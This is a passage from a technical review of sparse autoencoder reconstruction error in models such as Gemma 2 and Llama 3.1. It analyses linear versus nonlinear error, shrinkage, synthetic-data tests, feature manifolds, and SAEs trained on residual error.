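| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 38% |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 0.06 | 29% |
| Infinite (extrapolated) | 0.19 | 0.03 | 16% |

The last row is the least certain, because its linear error is a small difference between two extrapolated numbers. The scaling fits at other layers showed that the constant in such a curve depends on the chosen formula and on how well the widest SAEs were trained, so a slightly different fit could reduce the difference to zero.

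The evidence for a constant FVU$_{nonlinear}$ is weaker outside the middle layers. Engels and colleagues repeated the regressions at layers 5 and 19 of the smaller Gemma model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one. The predictions of the error's length and direction were broadly similar, but FVU$_{nonlinear}$ fell somewhat as the width increased. The researchers treat this result as uncertain because Gemma Scope has few SAEs at these layers, which makes it hard to compare widths at the same L0.

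Even in the middle layers, a flat line over the available SAE widths does not show that there is a permanent floor, because a quantity that rises and then falls as SAEs improve is also nearly flat around its peak.

### Shrinkage

Part of the linear error could simply be shrinkage. If an SAE made all its reconstructions too short by the same percentage, the missing part would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, and a regression could easily predict it. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, so Engels and colleagues measured the angle between the predicted error and the activation. If the regression only reversed shrinkage, the cosine of this angle would be close to 1. It was about 0.5, so only about a quarter of the prediction's squared length lies along the activation.

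The 10% difference may not be shrinkage either. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, then $\|x\|^2 = \|\hat{x}\|^2 + \|e\|^2$, so even the best possible reconstruction is shorter than the activation. A reconstruction with 90% of the activation's length has 81% of its squared length. The error makes up the other 19%, which is an ordinary amount for an SAE.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, measured shrinkage more directly. They calculated the single number $\gamma$ by which one should divide all reconstructions to bring them closest to the activations:

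$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}.$$

An SAE that shrinks its reconstructions has a $\gamma$ below 1. For both Gemma Scope and the paper's own SAEs, $\gamma$ was close to 1, so uniform shrinkage can explain little of the linear error. Some latents could still be too strong and others too weak, with their errors cancelling on average.

When $\gamma$ is 1, the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction on average. This has a consequence for how to judge the regression, because some linear predictability then comes for free. Let $F$ be the share of the activation's squared length that the SAE leaves unexplained. Since $x = \hat{x} + e$, the average of $e \cdot x$ equals the average of $\|e\|^2$, which is $F\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$. Using $Fx$ as the prediction of the error leaves

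$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e - Fx\|^2 = (F - 2F^2 + F^2)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 = F(1-F)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2.$$

The original error was $F\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$, so this crude prediction already explains a share $F$ of it. For an SAE that leaves 20% unexplained, the baseline for an $R^2$ of 50% is therefore about 20%, not zero.

### What a linear error can consist of

Engels and colleagues hypothesize that the linear error contains dense components as well as features the SAE has not learned, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. A commenter on *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarized the paper slightly differently, equating the linear error with unlearned features and the nonlinear error with mistakes the SAE makes. A few artificial cases show how far a regression can support either reading.

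Consider first an SAE that reconstructs everything perfectly except along one direction, given by the unit vector $u$, which it ignores. Its error is

$$e = (u \cdot x)\,u = (uu^\top)\,x.$$

The error is a linear function of $x$, so $R^2$ is 1 whether $u$ carries a feature that is active on one token in a million or random noise on every token. The best matrix $B$ is $uu^\top$ in both cases. Telling them apart would require looking at the values of $u \cdot x$, which would be almost always zero for the rare feature and spread out for the noise.

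Now take an SAE that has learned a feature's direction exactly but misses weak activations, as a JumpReLU SAE does when its threshold is too high. Suppose that the feature's strength $t$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the latent stays off whenever $t$ is below 0.5. The error is $t$ below the threshold and 0 above it. Its mean is 1/8, its variance is $1/24 - 1/64 = 5/192$, and its covariance with $t$ is $1/24 - 1/16 = -1/48$. The variance of $t$ is 1/12. Therefore

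$$R^2 = \frac{(1/48)^2}{(1/12)(5/192)} = 0.2.$$

Only a fifth of the error's variance can be predicted linearly from the activation, even though the feature is perfectly linear and the SAE has learned its direction. This case supports the idea that nonlinear error comes from the SAE. But if the latent were always on at half the correct strength, the error would be $t/2$, with an $R^2$ of 1. So error introduced by the SAE can be mostly nonlinear or entirely linear.

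Absent features can also produce nonlinear error if they overlap with features that the SAE has learned. For example, two rare features might share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that $x = f_1 - f_2$. If the SAE has a latent for only the first, the error is the whole activation when $x$ is negative and zero otherwise. If the features are equally strong and equally common, the best linear prediction of the error is about $x/2$, with an $R^2$ of about 0.5. It captures half of the missing feature and also predicts an error when the first feature is active, where none exists. Shi and colleagues describe the general case, in which a decoder that sets negative values to zero can recover both features almost perfectly when they are sparse, but a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

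The problem is worse for very rare features. Suppose that a missing feature has strength $s$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and that learned features contribute unrelated variance $\sigma^2$ along its direction, which the regression cannot remove with the help of other directions. The best linear prediction then has

$$R^2 \approx \frac{p s^2}{p s^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

A feature ten times as strong as the typical interference ($s = 10\sigma$) scores 0.5 if it is active on one token in 100, but only 0.01 if it is active on one in 10,000. The rarest features, which Olah had in mind when he wrote about dark matter, could therefore end up almost entirely in the nonlinear error. Many missing features that together fill a region of activation space where there is little learned activity would still produce linear error, because the regression can predict that error without separating the features.

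These cases suggest a more general interpretation of $R^2$. Suppose that the error and the reconstruction are uncorrelated in every direction, and that the SAE leaves a fraction $f_i$ of the variance in direction $i$ unexplained. The best linear prediction in that direction is $f_i$ times the activation, which explains a fraction $f_i$ of the error there. The overall $R^2_e$ is then the average of these fractions, with more weight on directions that contain more error. Three SAEs with the same total FVU of 0.25 can have very different scores:

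| Where the SAE loses variance | $R^2_e$ | FVU$_{nonlinear}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% in every direction | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 50% in directions with half the variance, none elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 100% in directions with a quarter of the variance, none elsewhere | 1 | 0 |

An $R^2$ well above the FVU therefore means that the SAE does much worse in some directions than in others. Engels and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that there must be large subspaces the SAE mostly fails to learn, but the second row shows that $R^2$ can be 0.5 even when the SAE recovers half the variance in its worst directions.

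The change in linear error with SAE width is better evidence of the error's origin than the $R^2$ of any one SAE. In the rough calculation for layer 20, an eightfold increase in width removed almost 40% of the linear error. On the random vectors that Gao and colleagues used to simulate noise, the same increase would remove only about 8% of the error. Sparse latents can therefore learn at least some of the linear error much more easily than noise. We would expect this if the narrower SAE were missing features, although some of the new latents could instead be approximating dense structure.

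### Specialized SAEs

In the closest replication, O'Neill and colleagues repeated the regressions with JumpReLU SAEs trained on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs used the same layer, layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and had from 16,384 to about a million latents. They explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. Linear regression predicted the length and the vector of their errors less well than it did for Gemma Scope's errors, and FVU$_{nonlinear}$ was higher.

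O'Neill and colleagues conclude that specialized SAEs learn most of the linear features in their field and leave a smaller, more nonlinear error. The lower $R^2$ fits this explanation. An SAE that uses all its latents for medicine should miss fewer features in medical text, much as the SAE that Muhamed, Diab and Smith fine-tuned on physics covered more physics terms.

The higher FVU$_{nonlinear}$ fits less well. FVU$_{nonlinear}$ is a fraction of the variance of the activations, not of the error, so a higher value on the same text means that the nonlinear error grew in absolute terms even though the total error shrank. This is possible because the nonlinear error is the nonlinear part of the SAE's output. An SAE that responds selectively to many medical concepts may reconstruct more of the activation and also have an output that is further from any linear function of the activation.

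The experiment also cannot confirm that FVU$_{nonlinear}$ is constant at a fixed L0, because O'Neill and colleagues raised the target L0 from 20 to about 650 as they widened the dictionaries. They used a model and layer that Engels and colleagues had already studied, so the evidence from other model families still comes mainly from the original Llama 3.1 results.

### Linear channels beside the dictionary

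If part of the error is linear, a linear function could reconstruct that part. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a low-rank channel for dense information, which would pass a limited number of directions around the sparse dictionary. In an autoencoder, the rank must be limited because an unrestricted linear channel could copy the activation from input to output, making the dictionary unnecessary.

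In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues tested a channel of this kind at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The channel had only 24 dimensions, but it reduced the number of dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, by up to 84%. It mainly captured the directions of greatest variance and a few dimensions with extreme values. Removing the component it captured from the activations raised the model's prediction loss to 7.5 times its normal level, so the component is not noise. Removing the 24 largest principal components, which span nearly the same space, raised the loss to only 2.8 times normal.

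In an earlier study, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace that dense latents span and trained new SAEs on what was left. Few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that the density comes from the activations rather than the training procedure. Some dense latents tracked a token's position in the text, and others tracked its part of speech.

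Both studies are evidence that linear structure in activations can be both dense and useful to the model, so a linear error need not consist of rare features. They do not establish how much of the error comes from such structure. Ordinary SAEs already reconstruct much of the dense component, though they need many latents. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, even removing the 787 latents most closely aligned with the component did far less damage than removing the component itself.

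A transcoder can include a linear map without a rank limit because its target output differs from its input, so the map can't solve the task by copying the input. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) added such a map to a sparse transcoder and trained the two together. The combination approximated the MLP better than the sparse part alone, and its latents were no less interpretable.

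Delisle and Tan used a one-dimensional channel, removing the first principal component (PC1) before training their SAEs and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This lowered the error outside PC1 by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models. A single dominant direction therefore accounts for little of what these SAEs miss in most models.

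## Models of activations and tests on synthetic data

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model's activations, so researchers cannot directly check what causes each part of an SAE's error. But they can write down a model of how activations arise, work out what errors an SAE would make on those activations, and test SAEs on artificial data whose features they chose.

### The three-part error model

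Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of $N$ sparse features plus a dense component:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j w_j + \mathrm{Dense}(x).$$

As before, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j$ is its strength. They number the features from the most to the least common and assume that an SAE with $m$ latents learns the first $m$. It learns them imperfectly, with strengths $\hat f_j$ and directions $\hat w_j$. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation leaves

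$$e = \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \le m}\big(f_j w_j - \hat f_j \hat w_j\big)}_{\text{introduced error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j > m} f_j w_j}_{\text{absent features}}.$$

The published formula has the opposite sign on the middle term, a slip that does not affect the argument.

Only the last sum must shrink as the dictionary grows. Engels and colleagues suppose that the other two terms stay mostly constant. That would explain why the total error levels off as the SAE gets wider, and why the tokens that a small SAE reconstructs badly are also hard for a large one.

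If the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error, its length on a token should help to predict a larger SAE's error on the same token. Engels and colleagues added this length to the regression that predicts a larger SAE's errors from a smaller one's, and the unexplained variance fell by at most 5%. They count this as support for the hypothesis, but any other component that persists as SAEs grow could produce the same small improvement.

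### Why the length of the error is predictable

The model also explains how a linear regression can predict a squared length. Suppose that a vector $v = \sum_j f_j w_j$ is a sum of features with perpendicular directions of length 1. Then $\|v\|^2 = \sum_j f_j^2$. A regression with the weight vector $a = \sum_j b_j w_j$ predicts $a \cdot v = \sum_j b_j f_j$, so it replaces each $f_j^2$ with a multiple of $f_j$. To make the replacement correct on average, Engels and colleagues set

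$$b_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f_j]}.$$

If each feature is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_j$, this gives $b_j = s_j$, and the prediction is exact, with a correlation of 1 between predicted and true values. For example, two features with strengths 2 and 3 give a squared length of 4 when only the first is on, 9 when only the second is on, and 13 when both are on, and the weight vector $2w_1 + 3w_2$ gives the same three values.

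With varying strengths, the prediction is no longer exact. Engels and colleagues work through the case in which strengths follow a Poisson distribution, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. At a rate of 1, the averages of $f$, $f^2$, $f^3$ and $f^4$ are 1, 2, 5 and 15. The covariance of $f$ and $f^2$ is therefore $5 - 2 = 3$, and their variances are 1 and 11. The correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{3}{\sqrt{1 \cdot 11}} = \frac{6}{\sqrt{44}} \approx 0.90,$$

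which corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.82. The paper prints $6/\sqrt{66}$, or about 0.73, but its own general formula gives 0.90.

A Poisson feature with rate 1 is active 63% of the time, so it is not very sparse. For a feature that is rarely active and has strength $g$ when active, the $R^2$ approaches $\mathbb{E}[g^3]^2 / (\mathbb{E}[g^2]\,\mathbb{E}[g^4])$. This is 0.94 if $g$ is spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and 0.75 if $g$ follows an exponential distribution. Sparse features can therefore produce $R^2$ values like those measured on real SAE errors even if their strengths vary.

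Real features are not perpendicular, which adds a term $f_i f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$ to the squared length for each pair that is active together. These terms are small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active at once. To check this, Engels and colleagues took an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known directions, and trained a regression to predict their squared lengths. The dot product of the regression's weight vector with each latent's direction was close to that latent's average activation, as it must be for the argument to hold.

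They then applied the same test to the separate parts of the activation, using 329 SAEs. The squared length of the activation itself was almost perfectly predictable. The nonlinear error scored clearly lower than the linear error. They take this as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer features the SAE has not learned yet.

However, a vector can pass this test without containing sparse features. If a dense coefficient is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best linear prediction of its square has $R^2 = 2\mu^2/(2\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$. This is 0 when the mean is zero, 0.67 when the mean equals the standard deviation, and 0.89 when it is twice as large. Noise could also pass if its strength varied with context. If it were stronger in computer code, for instance, a regression could predict its length from a "code" direction in the activation. A low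 score doesn't rule out sparse features either, since a regression can miss very rare ones among the interference from common ones.

### Tests with known noise

For the error vector, Engels and colleagues assume that no linear function of the activation can predict any of the introduced error. If the dense component and the absent features are also perpendicular to the learned features, the regression recovers both, and the nonlinear error equals the introduced error. If they overlap with learned features, the regression recovers only part of them, so the nonlinear error is an upper bound on the introduced error.

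The assumption about introduced error biases the estimates in the opposite direction. To the extent that real SAEs introduce linear errors, for instance by halving a latent's strength, the method underestimates introduced error and overestimates the dense component.

To test the method, Engels and colleagues built data from an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 16,384 latents. They treated its reconstructions as if they were activations, since these are sparse sums of directions that they knew, and passed them through the SAE a second time. They deleted latents to simulate absent features and added Gaussian noise to the input to simulate a dense component. For introduced error, they added Gaussian noise to the output. They then estimated both noise components from the regression, as they had done for real activations, and compared the estimates with the amounts they had added:

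| Noise added | Correlation with estimated dense component | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| To the input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| To the output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each estimate mostly follows the right kind of noise. But a correlation does not show whether an estimate is the right size, since one that was always half the true amount would still have a correlation of 1. Engels and colleagues also note that the 0.14 means some of the nonlinear error could come from the dense component.

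A more serious limitation is that the noise added to the output was independent of the activation, so no regression could have predicted it. The error that a real sparse autoencoder introduces is a fixed function of the activation, and part of it may be linear. The experiment therefore cannot test the assumption that introduced error is nonlinear.

A second version of the test failed. Engels and colleagues generated 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, with frequencies that followed a power law and about 100 directions active at a time. They simulated an SAE by leaving some directions out of the sum and adding no noise. All the error came from these missing directions, so the regression should have recovered it however many were missing. But the variance explained by the reconstruction and the regression together followed a parabola as the number of missing directions changed,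 and was lowest in the middle of the range.

A short calculation gives the same shape. Suppose that the missing features carry a share $F$ of the variance, spread evenly over all directions. The regression cannot separate them from the other features, so its best guess for the error is $Fx$. As with the baseline for shrinkage, this leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{nonlinear} = F(1 - F),$$

which is a parabola with a maximum of 0.25 at $F = 0.5$. The nonlinear error in this case consists entirely of absent features.

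The formula also gives an estimate of the effect such features could have in a real SAE. At layer 20, a 64-fold increase in width lowered the FVU from roughly 0.31 to 0.22. If absent features spread evenly over all directions caused all of that error, FVU$_{nonlinear}$ would fall only from 0.21 to 0.17, which is close to flat over a limited range of widths. But the real error is more linear than this. At the smallest width, its $R^2$ is about 0.5, while the formula gives 0.31, so evenly spread features cannot be the whole explanation.

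Engels and colleagues suggest that the second test failed because random vectors lack the structure of SAE latents. This is plausible, but in the successful test, features that an SAE had learned stood in for those that SAEs miss. The method can separate the missing features from introduced error if they are arranged like the learned ones, but if they are more like random directions, much of the nonlinear error could consist of them. The nonlinear error may therefore be mostly introduced error, but the two tests do not establish this.

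### Wrong strengths with the right directions

The model does not specify how an SAE introduces error. One possible source is the encoder, which can fail even if every dictionary direction is correct. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example with three feature directions 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, the encoder recovers it exactly by setting negative values to zero. When all three are active, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their sum is the activation $(0.17, 0.3)$, and the same encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, losing two of the three features.

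The reconstruction is then $(0, 0.3)$, which leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length unexplained. A better encoder could have used the same dictionary to return strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct the activation exactly. These strengths also differ from the true ones, so even a perfect reconstruction would have misrepresented the features.

Cui and colleagues proved that an SAE recovers all features if the features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. When several are active, their theory predicts that features which overlap with others come out too weak or disappear. The theory covers a simplified SAE with no offsets and the same weights in the encoder and decoder.

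The *amortization gap* is the difference between the code an encoder produces and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with one linear map and a simple nonlinearity must have such a gap when it has to recover more sparse features than the activation has dimensions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that insufficient training can also cause a gap.

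### Recovering known features in toy data

The three-part model assumes that an SAE learns true features, starting with the most common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The feature directions were random, and each feature was active on 0.625% of samples, so each sample had 20 active features on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so they had room for every feature. The data contained no dense component.

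BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each sample, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent whose direction matched them with a cosine above 0.8. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, and JumpReLU SAEs also recovered almost no features. A plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find the features.

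The error of the BatchTopK SAE does not fit well into any part of the three-part model. Almost every feature was absent in the sense that no latent matched it. But the SAE combined directions that matched none of those features and still reconstructed two-thirds of the variance they produced.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a more realistic version in which the most common features were active on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about three in a million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This agrees with the assumption that SAEs learn features in order of frequency, although these SAEs learned far fewer than one feature per latent.

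The feature frequencies give a rough estimate of how much error came from absent features. The most common 43% of features produce about 99% of the variance, and the most common 7 to 9% produce between 50% and 60%. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, absent features could account for only about 1 percentage point of the TopK SAE's 29% error. The rest would then have to be introduced error, from wrong strengths or slightly wrong directions. For the other SAEs, absent features could have produced much more of the error.

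This toy setting is unusually hard for an encoder. When 20 random directions in 100 dimensions are active, they add interference with a standard deviation of about 0.45 to every other feature's score. An active feature of average strength scores about 1, and dozens of the more than 3,000 inactive features will score above that by chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 60 active features would cause only about a third as much interference, so encoder errors could be a smaller part of the total. The comparison depends on how many features are really active, which an SAE's L0 does not measure.

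*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur together more often than by chance, and others can be active only when a broader feature is, as "dog" requires "animal". The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, so most features cannot have their own latent. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite their poor reconstruction. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on this data, TopK did best and Matryoshka worst on both feature matching and reconstruction. The two papers used different training settings and different rules for matching latents to features, so their rankings are not directly comparable.

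Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs reconstructed the data better than the others but matched the true features poorly, because they used chance overlaps between features to reduce the reconstruction error. A more powerful encoder can therefore lower the error without bringing the SAE closer to the true features.

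The error can be zero even when no latent resembles the feature. Delisle and Tan proved this for data that varies along a single direction $v$. Two latents can point mostly away from $v$, one tilted toward a perpendicular direction $u$ and the other toward $-u$. At an angle of 80 degrees from $v$, each has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with it. When both are active at the same strength, their components along $u$ cancel, and their sum reconstructs the data perfectly. Infinitely many such dictionaries exist. If researchers delete one of the two latents to study its effect, they create a large error along $u$, a direction in which the data does not vary.

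On a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 160 active latents, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, the restricted one 79%, and one with fixed random directions 58%. They argue that the restricted SAE could not have aligned its latents with true features. This is somewhat too strong, because a latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature it learned in training. The comparison still shows that SAEs can reach ordinary levels of error with directions that are at best rough matches for features.

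SAEs can also be tested on models that play board games, a case between toy data and language in which the state of the board is known. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on chess models in which linear classifiers trained on labeled positions scored 0.98 at reading properties of the board from the activations. The best SAEs scored 0.48 when a single latent had to identify each property. The activations encoded the properties linearly, but the SAEs had no single latent for many of them.

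### Feature manifolds and tiling

Each of these toy features has a single direction, whereas a feature manifold, such as the circle for days of the week, is a curve or surface in several dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies whether such manifolds could keep SAEs from learning rarer features.

A ReLU SAE can reconstruct points on a circle with four latents, two for each axis, because latents cannot take negative values. But when SAEs trained on such points had more latents, they slightly reduced their total loss by "tiling" the circle, so that each latent responded to only a short arc. If another latent always lowers the loss on a common manifold, an SAE may keep adding latents there instead of learning a rare feature.

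Whether this happens depends on two exponents. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common feature is active with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n_i$ latents is proportional to $n_i^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means that features quickly become rare, and a small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. The best way to divide $N$ latents gives every feature the same benefit from one more latent, which leads to

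$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that receive at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, $\gamma$ is above 1 and the most common features take a fixed share of all latents, however many there are. The rarest feature to get a latent is then the one for which $N i^{-\gamma}$ is about 1, so the number of features learned grows only as

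$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide learns only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features, and the manifold took up about 97 million latents.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this situation. For hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, as they would if the feature varied in strength, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They consider this case more realistic, and in it few latents would go to manifolds instead of rare features.

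Their estimates of $\alpha$ are rough. They inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 from the frequencies of latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs, which fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. By their own definition, the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and tiling less of a danger. They also found few latents with nearly identical directions in Gemma Scope, though heavy tiling of a simple curve would produce many. But there is at least one clear case of crowding elsewhere. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE with 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used only two latents for that direction.

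In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs divide manifolds among their latents. They count a manifold as captured if a small, fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions it occupies, can reconstruct every point on it. The alternatives are "shattering", in which different latents cover separate regions, and "dilution", in which many overlapping latents jointly represent the manifold. They tested TopK SAEs with 512 latents on mixtures of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. Capture was best with about four active latents. The manifolds shattered with fewer and became diluted with more.

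In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found manifolds for colors, temperatures, years and other concepts. When they moved activations along these manifolds, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the model uses at least some of this structure. SAEs that explained roughly 85% of the variance needed far more latents to represent each manifold than the manifold has dimensions, which puts them in the diluted regime. For years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

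These reconstructions mostly preserved the shape of the manifolds, though only in fragments. A manifold that an SAE reconstructs well adds little to the error, however many latents it uses. It may affect the error mainly by taking up latents that could have represented rare features.

A poorly reconstructed manifold would add its own error. Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle and an SAE can use only one of $n$ evenly spaced latents to reconstruct each point. The unexplained share of the squared length is about 18% with 4 latents, 5% with 8 and 0.6% with 24. By symmetry, the best linear prediction of this error has an $R^2$ equal to the unexplained share, so with 8 latents about 95% of the error is nonlinear. A feature that the SAE is still tiling therefore leaves a mostly nonlinear error that shrinks as the dictionary grows.

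This does not match the flat FVU$_{nonlinear}$ in the middle layers of Gemma 2, unless the SAEs had already stopped adding latents to their manifolds. In that case, a limit on active latents could still make an SAE drop a manifold's weaker coordinates. The resulting error would be mostly nonlinear, and it would stay constant as SAE width grows but fall as L0 rises, which is what Engels and colleagues observed. Ordinary features with weak activations could also produce this pattern.

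### Measurements that could separate the accounts

The accounts differ most in how they expect the error to respond to a wider dictionary and to a better encoder:

| Cause of the error | Wider dictionary, same L0 | Better encoder, same dictionary | Linear predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Error falls | Little change | High in separate directions, low where they overlap with learned features |
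| Dense component | Little change | Little change | High in separate directions, low otherwise |
| Wrong strengths | Little change, by assumption | Error falls | From low to perfect, depending on the mistake |
| Manifolds still being tiled | Error falls, but rare features stay absent | Depends on how many latents may be active | Low |

Engels and colleagues made the comparison in the third column by keeping the dictionaries of Gemma Scope SAEs and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that builds up a sparse code in steps. They kept the number of active latents the same. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but FVU$_{nonlinear}$ hardly changed. If the nonlinear error came mainly from an encoder that picks the wrong latents or strengths, it should have fallen noticeably. Wrong directions, the limit on active latents, or absent features are therefore more likely causes. The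 evidence is not conclusive, since gradient pursuit does not always find the best code and, like Matching Pursuit, may reduce error by exploiting chance overlaps.

Synthetic data could show how much nonlinear error features missing from an SAE produce on their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an "oracle" SAE for the SynthSAEBench data. This SAE has the exact directions and strengths of 4,096 of the 16,384 features. It adds no error of its own, and the data has no dense component, so all its reconstruction error comes from the missing features. Running Engels and colleagues' regression on that error would show how much of it looks nonlinear when features are correlated and hierarchical, a case that neither of their synthetic tests covered.

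Researchers could test for manifolds by varying one concept, such as the day of the week or the temperature, while keeping the rest of the text the same. If an SAE tiles the concept, the error should be lower near the center of each latent and higher between neighboring centers, and a wider dictionary should make these peaks in error smaller and closer together. Noise unrelated to the concept would not produce this pattern.

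## Attempts to recover features from the error

Researchers have trained a second SAE on the error, which should recover some of the features the first SAE missed if the error contains any. They have also added a separate channel for dense structure, which should reduce the error if the error contains such structure.

### SAEs trained on the two parts of the error

Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. Both errors came from a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, about 60 of them active per token, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They chose this SAE because the two parts of its error are about equally large. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE for the linear error had converged to an FVU of about 0.54 and the SAE for the nonlinear error to about 0.59. The new SAEs therefore explained about 46% of the variance in the linear error and 41%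 of the variance in the nonlinear error.

They also tested how easily a language model could describe the new latents. Llama 3.1 70B read the excerpts on which a latent was most active, wrote a description, and then predicted from the description alone whether the latent would be active on other excerpts. The test covered 1,000 random latents from each SAE, with 70 excerpts that activated each latent to varying degrees and 50 that did not. Scores were about 5 percentage points higher for the linear error at every level of activation.

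With 1,000 latents in each group, the gap is unlikely to come from the choice of latents. But all the data came from one original SAE, so the result may not hold for other SAEs, and differences between training runs could explain part of the gap. The gap is also small for the conclusion it supports. If the linear error were full of unlearned features and the nonlinear error had none, the SAE for the nonlinear error should have done far worse.

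Suppose the nonlinear error were random noise of equal strength in all 3,584 dimensions, and the new SAE had the same width and sparsity as the original. The 60 best-matching directions out of 16,384 would each capture about nine times as much variance as an average direction. Together they would explain roughly $60 \times 9 / 3584$, or 15%, of the noise's variance. The new SAE explained 41% of the variance in the actual nonlinear error, so that error probably has considerable structure, although noise concentrated in fewer dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct.

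That structure might not consist of missing features. The nonlinear error equals the nonlinear part of the original SAE's output with the sign reversed, and that output is a sparse sum of dictionary directions. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error could therefore do fairly well by relearning the original latents with their directions reversed. These latents would be about as easy to describe as the originals but would reveal no new features. Comparing the new directions with the old ones would show how often this happens.

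### Latents for a new field or language

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained SAEs to predict the errors that an existing SAE makes on one kind of text, leaving the existing SAE unchanged. The added SAE reads the same activation $x$ and predicts the error $e$. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs, $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The added SAE has 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and no decoder offset, so it contributes nothing when all its latents are off.

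They tested this at layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, with an SAE that they had trained on educational web pages, and at the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with a Llama Scope SAE. For each kind of text, they trained the added SAE on 1 billion tokens:

| Model | Text | Variance explained before | Variance explained after | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
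| Qwen-2.5-7B | Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Russian | 65.7% | 71.3% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 55.1% | 70.2% | 34% |
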